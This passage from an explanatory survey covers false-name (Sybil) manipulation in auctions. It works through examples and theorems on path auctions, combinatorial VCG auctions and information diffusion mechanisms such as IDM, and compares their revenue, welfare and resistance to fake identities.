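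The proof shows how the penalty can hurt an honest owner. Suppose that a link's owner would receive 1 when she beats a rival who bids 1. If the link is split in two, the pieces together must not earn more than the whole, so at least one of them can receive no more than half. After d splits, some piece can receive no more than 2<sup>−d</sup>. Now suppose that this piece is a real link with its own owner, whose cost is just above 2<sup>−d</sup>, and that the other links on her route cost nothing. She loses to the rival even if he bids 1. If his true cost is zero, the mechanism must still pay him at least 1, because he could have bid 1 and won, while the benchmark is only about 2<sup>−d</sup>.

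This is a worst case, and a mechanism can do much better on some networks. But no mechanism can beat the benchmark on every network. *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (2009) proves that, for a closely related benchmark, no incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism has a ratio below 1.

### Setting a reserve cost

The multiplying mechanism doesn't protect against identifier splitting by people who own several links. Iwasaki and colleagues' second mechanism does, but the organiser doesn't always buy a route. She first chooses a reserve cost r, which could be the cost of doing the job another way. She then adds a penalty of (1 − 2<sup>1−k</sup>)r to the total bid for any route with k names. She buys the route with the lowest adjusted cost, unless that cost is above r. She again pays each winner the highest bid with which they would still have won.

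With a reserve cost of 32, the owner of the 10-cost link receives 30 under one name. If she splits the link between two names, her route has a penalty of 16. She then receives a total of 18 if she bids 5 for each piece, or 28 if she bids zero for each.

The organiser never pays more than r in total, but she must reject many genuine routes, because a route with k names can win only if its total bid is at most r/2<sup>k−1</sup>. With a reserve cost of 32, a route with five people can win only if they offer their links for a total of 2 or less.

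Iwasaki and colleagues simulated this mechanism and VCG, with the same reserve cost, on 100 random networks, each with 40 points and 200 links. Every link had a different owner and nobody cheated, so the simulations measured only the cost of the protection. The mechanism's surplus, defined as the reserve cost minus the true cost of the chosen route, averaged about 80% of VCG's and never fell below about 60%. On these networks, the mechanism paid less than VCG when the reserve cost was below 1.8, and more when it was higher. VCG's payments levelled off as the reserve cost rose, but the other mechanism's kept rising, because its winning routes tended to have fewer links than their rivals and so gained from larger penalties. An organiser who sets the reserve cost too high therefore overpays even if everyone is honest.

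Iwasaki and colleagues left open whether any mechanism can prevent both kinds of splitting and always buy a route. They cite a proof by Du and colleagues that no mechanism can prevent both and always buy the cheapest route.

### Limiting what a group can receive

In 2016, Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed a *core-selecting* auction, which always buys the cheapest route but limits what groups of winners can receive together. The winners that any alternative route would replace cannot receive more in total than the replacement links cost. In the one-link example, the owner receives at most 30 in total, however many names they use.

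Many sets of payments satisfy these limits. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first maximize the total payment within the limits, then minimize the largest gap between any winner's payment and her VCG payment. They prove that core-selecting auctions are the only efficient path auctions in which no one can use false names to earn more than the VCG payment she would get under one name.

Despite the paper's title, this doesn't make the auction false-name-proof in the usual sense. An honest owner can receive less than her VCG payment, so she may gain by splitting her link. Suppose two people each own a link that costs 5, and the alternative route costs 30. VCG would pay them 25 each, while the core-selecting auction would pay them 15 each. If one of them splits her link into two pieces that each bid 2.50, her two names together receive about 18.33, and the other owner gets 11.67.

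Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy either. *Fast core pricing algorithms for path auction* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the others bid honestly, an owner can raise her bid up to her VCG payment before she loses. The simplest core-selecting auction pays winners their own bids, as in *First-Price Path Auctions* (Immorlica, Karger and colleagues). Splitting a bid among fake identities then leaves the total payment unchanged, but everyone has a reason to ask for more than her true cost.

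Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their auction on network data from Facebook, Google+, Twitter and Wikipedia, with costs based on the prices that 15,082 microbloggers asked for recommending something to their followers. They report that its overpayment was about 20% lower than VCG's. By their averages, the excess over the route's true cost fell by 14% on Google+ and 33% on Facebook. These figures assume that everyone bids honestly in both auctions. The most any one owner could have gained by bidding falsely averaged about 5% of the route's cost on Google+ and 10% on the other networks, so actual savings could be smaller.

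The payments can also be slow to compute, because the number of limits doubles with every link on the chosen route. On the Twitter network, the computation took almost three minutes on average. Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of limits for a route with n links from 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 to at most n(n + 1)/2.

### What the organiser can see

In an auction that spreads by invitation, an organiser who suspects fake names can start by checking the winner's critical sequence. There, a's simplest attack would produce a run of names that each invite only the next one, bid little and receive equal rewards. A very high winning bid from someone only one other buyer could invite is a sign of a fake winner.

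But a can disguise the attack. Suppose she invites b from her first account and uses her second, a<sub>1</sub>, which bids zero, only to invite c. The first account still receives 60. The second receives 90 − 50 = 40, because b would remain in the auction without it. She earns 100 instead of 120, but her accounts no longer receive equal rewards.

The organiser would see the same reports if a<sub>1</sub> were a real person who valued the item at zero and was the only one who knew c. In that case, a could not have reached c alone, and the 40 would be a reward for a real introduction. VCG uses only the bids and invitations, so the payments are the same in both cases and the seller loses 50.

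The seller can be sure that some buyers are real. She knows her own contacts, and a buyer who can hear of the sale by two routes with no other buyer in common cannot be fake, since every route to a fake name passes through its owner. In the example network, this clears only a and d, and a could have invented both b and c. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that any name their graph-based method doesn't clear could be fake, because some true network with a fake name in that position would produce the same reports. If the seller excluded every uncleared name in the example, she would be back to selling the item to d for 20.

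Paying less for longer chains has the opposite problem: it tempts separate people to pose as one. Under Iwasaki and colleagues' multiplying mechanism, two people whose links cost 5 each would receive 20 in total when the alternative is a single link that costs 30. They would receive 30 if they bid as one owner. Zhang and Tang (2023), in *Collusion-Proof and Sybil-Proof Reward Mechanisms for Query Incentive Networks*, find the same conflict in networks where people earn rewards for passing on a question until someone can answer it. They prove that no reward rule can prevent both splitting and merging while keeping certain other essential properties. To tell a real chain from a fake one, an organiser needs evidence from outside the auction, such as who owns the bank account that receives each reward.

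## Testing VCG for fake identities when several goods are sold

Fake identities can defeat VCG even without invitations or rewards if the organiser sells more than one good. In a *combinatorial auction*, the organiser sells several goods at once, and bidders can bid on any bundle of them. A bidder can then report that two goods are *complements*, meaning that they are worth more to her together than separately. She can use fake identities to lower her own price. She cannot collect the same reward several times, as she could on a network, because everyone hears of the sale directly and so VCG never pays anyone.

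A bidder can't gain from fake identities in a single-item VCG auction. The winner pays the highest bid made under any other name, so bidding again under a second name can raise her price but never lower it.

### How a second name lowers the price

In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, two goods, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 values each at 7 and the pair at 14. Bidder 2 wants only the pair, which she values at 12. If both are honest, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays 12, for a gain of 2.

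Suppose bidder 1 instead bids 7 for A under one name, 1a, and 7 for B under another, 1b. Both names win. Without 1a, bidder 2 would win the pair, and the other bidders' total reported value would be 12. With 1a, that total is 7, which is 1b's bid for B. So 1a pays 12 − 7 = 5. By the same calculation, 1b also pays 5, so bidder 1 pays 10 in total instead of 12.

Bidder 2 loses the same 12 as before, but VCG now subtracts 1b's bid from 1a's charge, and 1a's bid from 1b's. Higher bids therefore make both names cheaper:

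| How bidder 1 bids | Total payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| one name, 14 for the pair | 12 | 2 |
| two names, 7 each | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 |
| two names, 9 each | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 |
| two names, 12 each | 0 | 14 |

Bidding above her true values is risky for bidder 1. If a third bidder had bid 10 for A, bidder 1 would have won A for 10 under the name she used to bid 12, although A is worth only 7 to her.

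The attack can also change who wins. Conitzer and Yokoo describe two bidders who each want only the pair, one valuing it at $100 and the other at $80. The second bidder loses if she bids honestly. If she bids $80 for each good under separate names, she wins both and pays $20 for each. Welfare falls from $100 to $80, and revenue from $80 to $40.

### No efficient auction is Sybil-proof

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no payment rule can make an efficient combinatorial auction Sybil-proof, or "false-name-proof" in their terms. Their definition includes individual rationality, since a bidder can always stay out.

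Suppose such an auction exists. Choose two numbers b and c with b > c, such as 7 and 5. In each step, bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at b + c, which is 12 in this example.

1. Bidder 1 wants only A, bidder 3 wants only B, and each has a value of b. Efficiency requires that they both win, since 14 is more than 12. Bidder 1 would still win with any bid above c, so she pays at most c, by the same argument that limited the winner's payment in the two-buyer network. The same goes for bidder 3.
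2. Bidder 3 leaves, and bidder 1 now values each good at b and the pair at 2b. She wins both goods. If she used two names, she could recreate the first step and pay at most 2c. The auction must therefore charge her at most 2c, or 10, when she uses one name.
3. Bidder 1 now values each good at d, where d is more than c but 2d is less than b + c. For example, d could be 5.5. The pair is worth 11 to her, so an efficient auction sells it to bidder 2. But if she reports the values from the second step, she wins the pair and pays at most 10. She gains at least 1 by lying, so the auction is not incentive compatible.

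To stop bidder 1 from splitting her bid, the organiser has to give her a discount on the pair, but that discount gives a bidder with lower values a reason to exaggerate them. This problem arises whatever the seller's revenue, so a subsidy would not help.

### Testing whether VCG is safe

VCG is still Sybil-proof for some kinds of bids. Write U(Y) for the highest total value that a set of bidders Y could get from all the goods. Yokoo and colleagues call this surplus function *concave over bidders* if, whenever Y is part of a larger set Z, adding a further group W satisfies

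$$U(Z\cup W)-U(Z)\;\le\;U(Y\cup W)-U(Y).$$

In other words, newcomers add less when more bidders are already present. The example fails this test. When only bidder 2 is present, adding 1b leaves U at 12, but when 1a is also present, adding 1b raises U from 12 to 14.

Yokoo and colleagues' proof that concavity makes VCG Sybil-proof also shows how much a bidder can save. If Y is the set of other bidders, then using 1a and 1b instead of winning the same goods under one name saves

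$$U(Y\cup\{1a,1b\})+U(Y)-U(Y\cup\{1a\})-U(Y\cup\{1b\}).$$

In the example, this is 14 + 12 − 12 − 12 = 2. When concavity holds, it is never positive, and a bidder with more than two names can merge them one at a time without paying more. After an auction, an organiser can apply the same formula to any two winning names to calculate how much one person would have saved by using both.

Checking every possible set of bidders is hard, but a condition on individual valuations is enough. A bidder's valuation satisfies *gross substitutes* if raising the prices of some goods never makes her stop wanting a good whose price has not changed. Bidder 2's valuation violates this condition. If A and B cost 5 each, she buys both, but if the price of B rises to 8, the pair costs 13 and she no longer wants A either. Bidder 1's valuation satisfies the condition because she wants A whenever it costs less than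 7, whatever B costs.

If every bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes, and extra goods never reduce anyone's value, the surplus function is concave and VCG is Sybil-proof. This covers auctions of identical items in which each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the previous one. When only two goods are for sale, the organiser only needs to check that no bidder values the pair at more than the sum of the two goods' separate values.

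These conditions must hold for bidders' declared values as well as their true ones. Suppose that bidder 2 values each good at 6 and the pair at 12. If she reports this, bidder 1 pays 12 under one name and 6 + 6 = 12 under two. But if she reports that she wants only the pair, bidder 1 again pays 2 less by splitting. Bidder 2 has no reason to misreport, but bidding under one name is a dominant strategy only if it is best whatever the others report.

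An organiser who wants the guarantee must therefore reject bids that break the condition. She could, for example, let bidders state only a separate price for each good. But Conitzer and Yokoo point out that organisers often choose combinatorial auctions because the goods are complements, so this restriction would defeat the purpose of many such auctions.

### The other bidders' combined valuation

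Whether a bidder gains by bidding under several names depends on how the other bidders value the goods. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) gives a test for this. Let u(S) be the highest total value that the other bidders could get from a set of goods S. A bidder cannot gain this way if u is *submodular*, which means that adding a good to a set never raises u by more than adding the same good to a subset of it.

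To see why, suppose that two of her names win the sets S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>, and the other bidders get the remaining goods, T. Without the name that won S<sub>1</sub>, the organiser could have given S<sub>1</sub> to the other bidders, so that name pays at least u(T ∪ S<sub>1</sub>) − u(T). The other name pays at least u(T ∪ S<sub>2</sub>) − u(T). If she had won both sets under one name, she would have paid u(T ∪ S<sub>1</sub> ∪ S<sub>2</sub>) − u(T). When u is submodular, this is no more than the sum of the other two amounts.

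In the two-good example, the pair is worth 12 to bidder 2, but neither A nor B alone is worth anything to her, so both lower limits are zero. Bidder 1 reaches these limits when each of her names bids 12.

It isn't enough for each bidder's own valuation to be submodular. Lehmann and colleagues show this with three goods and three bidders:

| Bidder | A | B | C | Value of a bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
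| Red | 3 | 5 | 3 | the sum, but never more than 6 |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | 0 | the sum |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 5 | the sum |

Green wins A and C, and Red wins B. Without Green's goods, Red and Blue together get 5. Adding either A or C would raise this to 6, and adding both would raise it to 8, because Red could take A and C and leave B for Blue. A and C are therefore complements for Red and Blue as a group, although they aren't for either bidder alone. Green pays 3 if it bids under one name and 2 if it bids under two, 1 for each good.

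The example disproved an earlier claim by Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara that VCG is safe whenever no bidder treats the goods as complements. The gross substitutes condition avoids this difficulty because if every bidder's valuation satisfies it, their combined valuation does too.

### Withdrawing fake bids after the auction

So far, each fake name has paid for what it won. But a bidder might abandon some of her fake names after she sees the result, for example by no longer checking their e-mail accounts.

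In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, bidder 1 bids $100 for A and B together, bidder 2 bids $40 for A, and bidder 3 wants only B, which she values at $20. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays $60. Bidder 3 cannot gain from fake names if she has to pay for everything they win, because winning B alone costs her $60, and winning both costs her at least $40 for A on top of B's price.

But suppose she bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. Both bids win, and she owes $40 under the first name and nothing under the second. If she abandons the first name, she gets B for free. Nobody gets A, so welfare falls from 100 to 20 and the seller receives nothing.

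Guo and Conitzer (2012) define a stronger form of Sybil-proofness in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* that also rules out this attack. The auction must be Sybil-proof in the usual sense, and an honest bidder must never gain from the arrival of another bidder. Otherwise, she would invent the other bidder and then abandon that name.

VCG meets the stronger requirement whenever the combined valuation of every possible set of bidders is submodular. Guo and Conitzer also prove the converse, provided that bidders may report additive valuations, in which a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. In the proof, a bidder places enormous fake bids on some of the goods, which removes them from the auction. If the other bidders wanted those goods together with the ones she really wants, her price falls. In the example, her fake bid for A made B useless to bidder 1, so the price of B fell from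 60 to zero.

Guo and Conitzer note that withdrawals have occurred in US government auctions of radio spectrum. An organiser could run the auction again without the names that failed to pay, but an honest winner might then lose her goods. A bidder with many names could also learn about the other bids from the first result and then withdraw all but her most useful bid.

### What a Sybil-proof auction costs

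The simplest Sybil-proof alternative is the *Set mechanism*, which sells all the goods as one bundle in a second-price auction. Extra names don't help a bidder because only one name can win. But if m bidders each value a different good at just under 12, and another bidder values all m goods together at 12, the last bidder wins everything and welfare is barely more than 1/m of the maximum. It can't be lower than 1/m, because an efficient allocation has at most m winners and none of them values their goods at more than the winning bid.

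The *Minimal Bundle mechanism* can do better by giving the winner only the goods she needs. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate it with four goods and five bidders, each of whom wants one particular bundle:

| Bidder | Bundle wanted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 100 |
| 2 | C and D | 80 |
| 3 | B and D | 70 |
| 4 | C | 60 |
| 5 | A | 50 |

The Set mechanism sells all four goods to bidder 1 for 80. The Minimal Bundle mechanism sells her only A and B, then moves down the list of bids and sells C and D to bidder 2. Each winner pays the highest bid for a bundle that overlaps with hers, which is bidder 3's bid of 70. Welfare is 180. If bidder 1 bought A and B under separate names, she would pay 50 + 70 = 120 instead of 70.

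This works well only if bidders have no use for the remaining goods. Guo and Conitzer point out that if every good is worth at least a little to everyone, the mechanism sells everything to one bidder, just as the Set mechanism does.

Another proposed mechanism gives each bidder a separate price for every good. The price is the most that the good could add to the value of any bundle for any other bidder. Splitting a purchase does not change the total price, and extra bidders can never lower it, so neither fake names nor withdrawals help. If all valuations are additive, this is the same as holding a second-price auction for each good.

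With complements, however, the prices can be too high for anyone to buy. In Yokoo and colleagues' example, each good could add 12 to bidder 2's value once she has the other, so bidder 1 would have to pay 12 for a good she values at 7. Bidder 2 would have to pay 7 + 7 = 14 for a pair she values at 12, and the organiser would sell nothing.

In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) prove that with m goods and at least m + 1 bidders, no Sybil-proof replacement for VCG can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the maximum welfare. The result covers auctions that don't use randomness, treat all bidders alike and all goods alike, and satisfy *independence of irrelevant good*. This condition means that a bidder who wins everything still does so after the organiser adds a good that only she wants.

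The proof for two goods shows why the organiser has to give up so much. Suppose bidder 0 bids 12 for the pair and bidder 1 bids 11.9 for A. If A were the only good for sale, an auction with any welfare guarantee would have to sell it to bidder 0, the higher bidder. Adding B, which only bidder 0 wants, doesn't change this, so she wins both.

Now bidder 2 arrives and bids 5.9 for B. Bidder 1 values A at 11.9, so selling A to her and B to bidder 2 would give the highest total value, 17.8. But the auction cannot sell to bidder 1 alone, because she could then have invented bidder 2 in order to win. If bidder 2 wins, bidder 2 would also win with a bid of 11.9 and pay at most 5.9. Because the auction treats the goods alike, bidder 1 would then win A for at most 5.9 too. Bidder 1 could therefore have invented a bidder who bids 11.9 for B and won both goods for at most 11.8, which is less than A alone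 is worth to her. To prevent both manipulations, the auction must still sell the pair to bidder 0, for a welfare of 12, about two-thirds of the maximum.

Each additional good allows another bidder like bidder 2, who must also lose. With ten goods, the limit is 2/11, or about 18%. The Set mechanism guarantees 10%, and some more sophisticated mechanisms guarantee nothing. Iwasaki and colleagues designed an *adaptive reserve price* mechanism that reaches the limit, but it is Sybil-proof only if each bidder wants a single bundle.

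Protecting against withdrawals lowers the achievable guarantee further. Guo and Conitzer show that, under the same condition on irrelevant goods, no auction with this protection can guarantee more than 1/m. No such auction can therefore have a better guarantee than the Set mechanism, although others may do better in typical cases.

### The case for keeping VCG

An organiser who cares only about welfare might do better to keep VCG and tolerate some fake names. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue for this when complementarity is limited. They measure complementarity with a number α ≥ 1. A valuation is *α near-submodular* if the value a good adds to a bundle is never more than α times the value it adds to any smaller part of that bundle.

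In one example, a company called Dodgers values either of two broadband licences at $1 billion and the pair at $8 billion. A licence adds $1 billion on its own but $7 billion if Dodgers already has the other, so α is 7. Its rival, Horizon, needs only one licence, which is worth $4 billion to it. Horizon loses if it bids honestly. If it enters under two names that each bid $8 billion for a different licence, it wins both for a total of $2 billion, and welfare falls from $8 billion to $4 billion.

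Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta prove that welfare under VCG is at least 1/(1 + α) of the maximum in every *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no bidder can gain by changing only her own bids. This holds however many bidders use fake names, provided that all valuations and bids are α near-submodular and nobody bids in a way that could cause her a loss. If only one bidder uses fake names, the guarantee holds even when her bids violate both conditions on bids. In that case, the guarantee is almost the best possible, because welfare in some examples is no more than 1/α of the maximum.

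The proof considers what would happen if each bidder switched to an honest bid. She could then win her bundle from the efficient allocation by paying the value that others reported for the displaced goods. Limited complementarity bounds these payments. If W is the equilibrium welfare and W* is the maximum, the bidders' gains must add up to at least W* − αW. Since W is at least the sum of those gains, W ≥ W* − αW, which gives the result.

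This guarantee does not depend on the number of goods. It exceeds the limit of 2/(m + 1) for Sybil-proof auctions whenever α is below (m − 1)/2, which is 4.5 for ten goods. When no bidder treats the goods as complements and α is 1, VCG guarantees half the maximum, while the Set mechanism may achieve only 1/m of it.

But there is no guarantee when a bidder wants only a complete bundle, because a good can add nothing to a smaller bundle and a lot to a larger one. If a bidder who values the pair at 1 faces bidder 2 from the first example, she can bid 12 for each good under separate names and get both for free. Bidder 2 would have to pay 24 to win, so this is an equilibrium, and welfare is 1 instead of 12.

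The guarantee also does not extend to revenue, which is zero in this case, and an auction may have no Nash equilibrium of the kind the theorem covers. The organiser therefore needs to know how strongly the goods complement one another, and to care more about who gets them than about revenue.

### Bidders who do not know the other bids

The attacks above work best if the attacker knows what others will bid. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies bidders who know only how likely different bids are. In its model, two identical items are for sale, and each bidder wants either one item, with probability q, or only the pair. Her value per item comes from the same distribution in both cases.

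In their example, a bidder wants the pair and values it at 1. She faces one rival, who wants either the pair at 0.8 or a single item at 0.4. Her total payment depends on which it is:

| The rival wants | One name | Two names, 0.5 each | Two names, 0.8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| the pair, at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| one item, at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Splitting raises the attacker's payment when the rival wants only one item. Each of the attacker's names keeps the rival from winning an item, so VCG charges 0.4 twice. With two bids of 0.8, the attacker loses 0.4 by splitting if the rival wants one item and saves 0.8 otherwise. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the rival wants one item is below two-thirds.

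Gafni and colleagues prove that this threshold holds generally for two bidders. If q is at least two-thirds, honest bidding is an equilibrium for every distribution of values, meaning that a bidder who expects the other to be honest cannot raise her expected gain by lying or using fake names. The result requires both kinds of bidder to have the same distribution of values. If those who want one item tend to have much lower values than those who want the pair, attacks can be profitable for any q below 1.

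With three or more bidders, no value of q below 1 is enough for every distribution. Suppose a bidder values one item at 1 and each of her rivals values items at 0.6 apiece. If the rivals all want pairs, her honest bid loses to a bid of 1.2. If she adds a fake bid of 0.5 for the other item, she wins both and pays 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, for a gain of 0.1. If at least one rival wants a single item, the fake bid loses and her price stays at 0.6, so adding it never leaves her worse off.

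More typical distributions give better results. Gafni and colleagues verified that when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a q above one-half is enough for honest bidding with three to nine bidders. In their tests, honest bidding required a higher q as the number of bidders grew, although they had expected fake names to be most useful when there are few rivals. Having many bidders therefore does not necessarily protect the organiser.

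Bidders who know nothing about the likely bids may be cautious. Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, model a bidder who compares two strategies by ignoring every case in which both give her the same payoff and choosing the one with the higher worst-case payoff in the remaining cases. They prove that if everyone bids this way, VCG maximizes welfare for any valuations, even when bidders can use fake names. Their proof requires bids to be multiples of a small fixed amount.

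Such a bidder never bids more in total across her names for a set of goods than the set is worth to her, because she could then make a loss. This rules out the two bids of 12 that gave bidder 1 the pair for free. It doesn't necessarily rule out two bids of 7, which add up to her true value. With those bids, the goods still go to the right person, but the seller receives 10 instead of 12.

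## Replacing VCG for one item when identities can be trusted

Even when the organiser knows that every name belongs to a different person, VCG can run a deficit if buyers invite one another. No diffusion auction can be efficient, incentive compatible, individually rational and non-deficit at once, so every replacement for VCG lacks at least one of these properties. The best-known replacement, the information diffusion mechanism (IDM), gives up some efficiency.

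### How the information diffusion mechanism works

Li and colleagues proposed IDM in the same 2017 paper that introduced diffusion auctions. Once the organiser has everyone's bids and invitations, she follows four steps:

1. Find the highest bidder and list her critical sequence.
2. Start with the first buyer in the sequence. Ignore the next buyer's branch, and check whether the current buyer has the highest bid among everyone else.
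3. If she does, she wins. If not, move on to the next buyer and check again. The highest bidder wins if nobody before her does.
4. Charge the winner the highest bid from outside her own branch. Pay each buyer before her the amount by which the price rose when the item moved on to the next buyer.

Number the buyers in the sequence from 1 to k, and again write h<sub>i</sub> for the highest bid from outside buyer i's branch. The winner, w, is the first buyer whose bid equals h<sub>i+1</sub>, or buyer k if there is no such buyer. The payments are

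$$p_w=h_w,\qquad p_i=h_i-h_{i+1}\ \text{ for } i<w,$$

and everyone else pays zero. The payments of the earlier buyers are negative or zero, so they receive money.

*A Redistribution Framework for Diffusion Auctions* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes these payments as if each buyer in the sequence bought the item from the one before. On the example network, c has the highest bid and her critical sequence is a, c. Without c, the highest bid is b's 50, which is more than a's 20, so a does not keep the item. In effect, a buys the item from the seller for d's bid of 30 and sells it to c for b's bid of 50, making a profit of 20.

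| | Second price, contacts only | VCG | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | d | c | c |
| Winner pays | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| a receives | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Seller's revenue | 20 | −10 | 30 |
| Welfare | 30 | 90 | 90 |

VCG rewards participant a for raising the highest bid from 30 to 90. IDM rewards her only for raising the price from 30 to 50, and the winner's payment always covers this reward.

### What the seller earns

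The seller's revenue is the winner's payment minus the rewards:

$$h_w-\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(h_{i+1}-h_i)\;=\;h_1.$$

Every term except h<sub>1</sub> cancels, so revenue equals the highest bid from outside the first critical buyer's branch. It is never negative or lower than VCG's revenue.

Under IDM, the seller also never earns less than she would in a second-price auction among her contacts. She tells her contacts directly, so nobody is critical to them. The first buyer's branch therefore contains no contact except possibly the first buyer herself, and the highest bid outside it is at least the second-highest bid among the contacts. Welfare is at least as high too, because the winner has to outbid every contact.

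The buyers can be grouped into *first-level branches*, each headed by a buyer to whom nobody is critical. Under IDM, the seller earns what a second-price auction would earn if each branch entered as one bidder with its best bid. In the example, the best bid is 90 in a's branch and 30 in d's, so the seller gets 30.

The seller therefore gains nothing from further competition inside the leading branch. Revenue would still be 30 if c's value were 1,000, but it would rise to 70 if d invited someone with a value of 70. A seller with only one contact earns nothing under IDM, no matter how many people that contact brings in, because everyone is in the same branch.

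### Why buyers bid honestly and invite everyone

Li and colleagues prove that IDM is incentive compatible by considering each position a buyer can be in.

Suppose buyer i passes the item on and receives a reward of h<sub>i+1</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>. Her own bid affects neither amount. She could keep the item by bidding above h<sub>i+1</sub> and paying h<sub>i</sub>. But her value is below h<sub>i+1</sub>, since otherwise her honest bid would have won, so keeping the item would gain her less than the reward. If she invites fewer people, h<sub>i</sub> stays the same and h<sub>i+1</sub> either stays the same or falls.

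The winner pays h<sub>w</sub>, which depends on neither her bid nor her invitations. If she bid low enough to pass the item on, her reward would be the highest remaining bid outside the next buyer's branch, minus h<sub>w</sub>. That bid is no higher than her value, so she would not gain.

A buyer outside the critical sequence gets nothing, and she cannot become critical to the highest bidder by inviting fewer people. She could win only by outbidding the highest bidder, and she would then pay that bidder's bid. Buyers who come after the winner cannot change the result, because the organiser ignores their bids when checking whether the winner keeps the item.

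Buyer a's options in the example show what the seller is paying for:

| Whom a invites | a's critical bid | If a wins | If a loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 30 | pays 30 | pays 0 |
| only b | 30 | pays 30 | pays 0 |
| only c | 30 | pays 30 | pays 0 |
| b and c | 50 | pays 30 | receives 20 |

The difference between the last two columns always equals the critical bid, as incentive compatibility requires. Buyer a earns nothing by inviting c alone, although c values the item most. She earns 20 only if she also invites b, whose losing bid raises c's price from 30 to 50. Under VCG, she would receive 60 for inviting c alone.

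### The cost in efficiency

IDM sometimes stops before it reaches the highest bidder. If a's value is 60, a has the highest bid outside c's branch, so a wins and pays 30. Welfare is then 60 instead of 90.

The organiser could not pass the item on to c and keep the same payment rule, because a could then gain by raising her bid. The highest bid outside c's branch would be a's own 60, so c would pay 60 and a would receive 30. By bidding 80, a could raise her reward to 50. IDM prevents this by selling the item to a whenever her own bid would set the next price.

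In the worst case, IDM gives the item to someone who does not want it. Suppose the seller knows only one buyer, who values the item at 0, and that buyer knows another who values it at 1. The first buyer is the only one outside the second buyer's branch, so her bid of 0 is the highest outside it, and she wins and pays nothing. VCG would give the item to the second buyer, but the seller would lose 1, as Xiao and colleagues point out. IDM gives the item to the first buyer for free on any line of buyers.

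These losses occur only when someone is critical to the highest bidder. If nobody is, the highest bidder's critical sequence contains only herself, so she wins and pays the highest bid from outside her branch.

### Raising revenue with smaller rewards

IDM calculates a buyer's reward by leaving out only the next buyer's branch. It belongs to a family of *critical diffusion mechanisms*, which Li, Hao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Diffusion and Auction on Graphs*. Other mechanisms in the family leave out more people, so they pay smaller rewards.

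For each buyer i in the critical sequence, the organiser chooses a set of invitations sent from within i's branch. She then works out g<sub>i</sub>, the highest bid that would remain without those invitations. The first buyer whose bid equals g<sub>i</sub> wins and pays h<sub>i</sub>, and each earlier buyer receives g<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>. As before, the highest bidder wins if no earlier buyer does.

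Three conditions keep the auction incentive compatible. Cancelling the chosen invitations must cut off the next buyer in the sequence. The choice of which invitations to cancel must not depend on what anyone in the next buyer's branch reports. Finally, buyer i's inviting more people must not remove anyone from the group that remains after the cancellation, so that extra invitations never reduce her reward.

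The seller's revenue is

$$h_1+\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(h_{i+1}-g_i).$$

Everyone who remains after the cancellation is outside the next buyer's branch, so g<sub>i</sub> is at most h<sub>i+1</sub> and no term in the sum is negative. IDM cancels only the invitations sent to the next buyer, so its g<sub>i</sub> equals h<sub>i+1</sub> and its revenue is the lowest in the family. Gu and colleagues note that it also has the highest efficiency.

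In the main example in *Diffusion and Auction on Graphs*, buyer B can reach a critical buyer, F, only through D and E. IDM keeps D and E in the auction when it calculates B's reward. Since E bids 6 and the highest bid outside B's branch is 1, B receives 5 and the seller earns 1. Li and colleagues instead cancel B's invitations to D and E. The highest remaining bid is then 4, so B receives 3 and the seller earns 3.

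The conditions also allow the organiser to cancel all of a buyer's invitations when she calculates that buyer's reward. In the example network, cancelling a's invitations removes b and c. The highest remaining bid is d's 30, so a receives nothing and the seller keeps all of c's payment of 50.

But this makes it easier for a to keep the item. If her value were 40, she would outbid d, win the item and pay 30. Under IDM, b's bid of 50 would still count, so the item would go to c. Revenue would be 30 in both cases, but welfare would be 40 instead of the 90 under IDM.

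Cancelling every invitation also means that a gains nothing by sending any. Inviting everyone is still a dominant strategy for her, but only because she is indifferent. If invitations take even a little effort, the seller may do better by using IDM and paying 20 to a.

### Paying buyers who are not critical

An organiser may want to reward people who helped spread news of the sale even though the winner could have heard of it without them. Guo and Hao describe two mechanisms that do this. The *fair diffusion mechanism* also pays buyers who help connect one critical buyer to the next. The *network-based redistribution mechanism* returns much of the revenue to buyers throughout the network.

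They compare the results on their larger network, where the highest value among the seller's contacts is 3 and the highest value overall is 12:

| Mechanism | Winner's value | Seller's revenue | Losers who receive money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price, contacts only | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| VCG | 12 | −2 | 3 |
| IDM | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Critical diffusion mechanism | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Fair diffusion mechanism | 11 | 4.67 | 3 |
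| Network-based redistribution mechanism | 11 | below 4 | 8 |

The critical diffusion mechanism in the table cancels the smallest set of a buyer's own invitations that cuts off the next critical buyer. This lowers the largest reward from 5 to 4, so the seller keeps an extra 1. The fair diffusion mechanism gives a third of that extra 1 to a buyer who is not critical.

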